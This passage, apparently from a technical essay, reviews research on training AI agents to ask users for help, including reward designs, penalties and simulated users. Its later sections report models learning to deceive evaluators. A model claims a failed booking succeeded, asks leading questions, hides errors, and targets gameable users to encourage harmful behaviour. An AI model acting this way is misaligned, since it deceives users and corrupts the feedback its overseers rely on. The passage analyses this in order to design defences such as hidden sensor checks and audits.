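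Worked examples can help a lot. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated household robot that has to fetch "the cup" when there are several. The robot can ask yes-or-no questions such as "Is it the red cup?" Adding a few examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its success rate from 56% to 96%, and it asked fewer questions. But in that test GPT-4o had a complete written description of the home. When the robot had to explore to find the cups, its success rate with examples was 62%.

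Trainers can also adjust the model itself to imitate examples. In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018), an agent that learned from examples when to ask had a success rate 9–10% higher than one that asked at random times. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a small model on about 40,000 successful runs, and it succeeded 48% of the time in new homes. On new tasks that needed more questions than the training tasks, it succeeded 34% of the time and asked only 80% of the minimum number of questions. It had apparently learned from the examples how many questions to ask, and didn't adjust when a task needed more.

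Another objection to copying people is that the questions they ask may not be the ones an agent needs, as *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) argues. People recognise objects easily, so they rarely ask what is next to them, although a robot with poor vision might need to. Similarly, a firmware engineer at a bench looks at the device's LED without writing down a question about it, so records of engineers at work would contain few such questions. Transcripts of telephone support would probably be better training material, because the person giving the advice can't see the device.

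### Rewarding questions

Reinforcement learning lets an agent discover which questions help it. Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent to find objects in simulated houses. At each step it could move, stop, or ask for one of three things: a description of its surroundings, a better description of the goal, or an easier goal on the way. Each move or request carried a penalty of 0.01, and the penalty for stopping was the remaining distance to the goal.

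In unfamiliar houses, the agent succeeded 19.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% without help. A policy that made about the same number of each kind of request, but mostly at random times, succeeded 12.7% of the time, so the agent had learned something about when to ask. When the researchers raised the penalty for every move and request to 0.5, the agent learned to stop immediately and failed every task.

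*Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) applies a similar reward to a robot that already knows how to navigate. The navigation model stays unchanged, and a second model learns when to call a person. Its training rewards success and penalises unnecessary human actions.

A reward for success alone may teach nothing if the agent almost never succeeds by chance. Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore gave the household robot

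reward = success + completed steps + useful questions − questions over budget − a small charge per step

Each term has its own weight. Another language model, which could see the simulator's hidden information, decided which questions would help identify the right cup. Training with different parts of this reward gave very different results in new homes:

| What earned a reward | Success | Questions asked, relative to the minimum needed |
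|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 0% | 0 |
| Completing steps towards it | 34.9% | 3.8 |
| Steps, useful questions and success | 89.8% | 2.6 |

Trinh and colleagues reward questions using Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the proportion of the agent's questions that are relevant and the proportion of gaps that those questions resolve. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps with 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%. Training on a version of this score improved both the questions and the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks. But Ask-F1 doesn't account for the user's effort, so it treats a question that takes a glance at a light to answer the same as one that takes a walk to the greenhouse.

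Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, base the agent's reward partly on how much effort the user needs to answer its questions. They rewrote precise requests as vague ones and gave the precise version to a simulated user. The agent gets a bonus of 0.05 if the user can answer all its questions from the precise request. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as reading code. It also earns a reward for following the user's preferences about how it communicates.

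In one of their tasks, the agent has to find which functions in a program need changing. The last column shows how often the agent avoided putting the user to unnecessary effort, and a wrong answer given without asking counts against it:

| Training | Accuracy (F1) | Low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task, effort and preference rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% |

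When trained on the task reward alone, the agent became much better at the task but no better at asking. The full reward improved both, and the agent learned to ask less when the request was precise. Sun and colleagues also report that, on coding tasks, real users were more satisfied with the trained agents.

These penalties would be wrong for a device. Asking the user to go and look at a relay would count as extra work and carry a penalty of 0.5, the equivalent of 30 minutes in the greenhouse example. A perfect answer would then leave a reward of 0.5, which is no better than guessing between two equally likely polarities, so the agent would learn never to ask. The high penalty makes sense for code, which the agent can read itself, but it can't look at the relay. Trainers should penalise requests for information the agent could have found, and deduct only for the user's time when it couldn't.

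### Rewarding help that changes the result

A question can be relevant and still make no difference, like the one about the status LED. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, try to reward only help that leads to progress. Their robot explores an unknown area and can alert a person, who may then send it to a new spot on the map. If the explored area grows by Δ after the person steps in, the reward is

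1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

If it doesn't grow, the robot loses 1 point. If nobody responds to the alert, the robot loses a point if it makes progress anyway but gains one if it stays stuck, since the alert was then justified. The robot learned from recorded and simulated runs without practising on people.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot while also checking the objects it had detected. The comparison was with a fixed rule that sent an alert whenever the robot stopped or covered no new ground:

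| | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per ten-minute session | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload rating (lower is better) | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Progress after an alert doesn't prove that the alert caused it. Under this formula, even slight progress after help earns more than 6 points, while ordinary progress earns 1, so a robot could gain by asking for help just before it would have moved on anyway. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it, and found that the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

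Trainers could use the same comparison as the reward for a device question. They would run the agent twice on the same simulated board, once with the user's answer and once with "can't tell", and reward the difference in outcome minus a penalty for asking. Before the penalty, an answer about the LED would earn 0. An answer about the relay would earn 1 on boards where the agent would otherwise have guessed wrong and 0 on the rest, or 0.3 on average. The reward that Li and colleagues use for PROUR takes less compute because it doesn't need a second run, but it measures only how much an answer helps predict the user's goal or, for questions to the verifier, the correct next action.

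### Adjusting the price during training

Instead of choosing a price, trainers can choose a limit and let the price adjust. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, did this for an agent that handles complaints about food deliveries. The cost in their study is compensation vouchers, not questions, but the method would work for either. They wanted the agent to offer vouchers in no more than 30% of conversations. After each training step k, they updated the price λ by

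λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + K₁eₖ + K₂Σe + K₃Δeₖ

where eₖ is how far the voucher rate is above the limit, Σe is the total excess so far, Δeₖ is the latest change in the excess, and the three K values set how strongly each affects the price. The price can't go below zero. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Price | Conversations with a voucher | User satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
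| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The fixed price made the agent offer fewer vouchers than allowed, and satisfaction was lowest. The satisfaction scores were close, though, and varied by about 0.1 between tests.

A limit on the number of questions is useful if users lose patience after, say, five. Otherwise, it seems better to penalize the agent for the minutes its questions take. An agent trained on boards with two hidden facts and limited to two questions per job may ask about two facts and guess the other two when a board has four.

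### Habits learned from a simulated user

Training can still produce an agent that asks too often. The household robot asked roughly two and a half times as many questions as it needed, even with a penalty for going over budget. Nguyen and colleagues let their agent ask for an even easier goal while it was already working on an easier one. When it was looking for new objects in familiar houses, its requests for easier goals rose from 1.0 to 4.5 per task, with almost no change in success. They found that the agent overestimated how much these requests would help.

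An agent can also learn to trust its user too much. Nguyen and colleagues assume a helper who is always present and knows the best route, and the household robot's simulated user always knows which cup is right. A greenhouse agent trained with a user like this, and with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, would ask about the relay and do whatever the user said. With a real user who is right 70% of the time, its expected reward would be 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, less than it would get by guessing. It would also have had no practice checking replies against the log or working safely while nobody answers.

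Nguyen and colleagues trained one agent with an uncooperative helper, who ignored the agent's request and answered a randomly chosen one instead. The success rate in unfamiliar houses fell from 19.8% to 16.1%, still far above the 3.0% without help. This suggests that agents can learn from an unreliable helper, but the helper's replies were true even when they were irrelevant. A user who looks at the wrong light gives a relevant but false answer, which is harder to detect.

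The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how simulated users for training have developed from cooperative to vague and emotional. For device work, trainers, like testers, need simulated users who sometimes get things wrong or don't reply. Trainers should also vary the boards. If every training board has an active-low relay, the agent will learn to assume one and will have no reason to ask, however small the penalty for asking.

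### When the user's report is the reward

In a simulator, trainers can check whether the heater works. In a real greenhouse, the user's message may be the only evidence, so a company training agents on real repairs may use "it works now" as the reward. The agent can then increase its reward by getting more favorable reports without making better repairs.

Suppose 70% of repairs work and users' reports are right 95% of the time. If the agent asks a neutral question, 68% of users report success. If it asks "It's working now, isn't it?" and 30% of users say yes without looking, the figure rises to 78%. Training on these reports would reinforce the leading question even though the same number of repairs work.

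Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically for feedback from people who see only part of what happened. Let G be the true value of the agent's work and G_obs the value it appears to have to the person giving feedback. The person's errors are then

overestimate = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimate = max(0, G − G_obs)

Training on the feedback maximises G_obs, which can lead to two problems. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent's work looks better than the best policy's because people overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the agent does worse work than the best policy because it spends effort on making people underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues prove that if what people see is fully determined by the true state, any policy that training on the feedback favours but that isn't truly the best must do at least one of these.

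In one of the paper's examples, an agent installing software can hide error messages, which gets a higher reward than leaving them visible if the person reading the log doesn't suspect it. Similarly, the greenhouse controller's firmware could show "Heater on" whenever it sends the command, and a user who trusts the display would report a success even if the heater stayed off. The agent could also overjustify by putting the user through ten demonstrations when two would be enough.

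The theory assumes that the agent sees everything and the person sees only part. But the user can see a device such as a heater and the agent can't, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Training can still reinforce whatever produces good reports, even if the agent doesn't know that the heater is broken.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports this kind of behaviour in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. A repair agent could likewise tell the user that the repair worked, or persuade them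 that the heater doesn't need testing.

In another setting, the model played a therapist, and only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise those users and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating the others properly. An agent trained on repair reports might similarly learn which users don't check, and its average results could still look good.

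The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on the behaviour. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then more often steered users away from booking. A filter would probably do even less for repairs, because the filtering model can't observe the heater either.

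These experiments used simulated users, but Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real evaluators. The trained models in that study misled evaluators about whether answers and code were correct. Developers still use satisfaction as a reward. The delivery agent that Gao and colleagues trained in 2026 gets its main reward from the simulated user's rating. When vouchers had no cost, the agent gave out more of them, which can please a customer without fixing the problem.

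Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people believe when they give feedback. In a small test, this led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. However, it requires knowing how people interpret what they see, and even perfect knowledge of that can leave the right reward uncertain. They also suggest letting people question the agent about what it did, and combining feedback that is easy to collect with a smaller number of complete observations that are harder to get.

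Complete observations are practical for devices, at least during training. Trainers can base the reward on a current sensor that the agent can't read, like the one suggested for testing. The user's report is then only an observation, and the agent gains nothing from a favourable report if the heater doesn't work. For repairs in real greenhouses, a technician could check a random sample. If a false claim of success earns 1 point when nobody checks, and technicians check one repair in twenty, the penalty for getting caught must exceed 19 points for the claim to earn less on average than an honest "not confirmed", which earns 0. If they check one in five, the penalty only needs to exceed 4 points.
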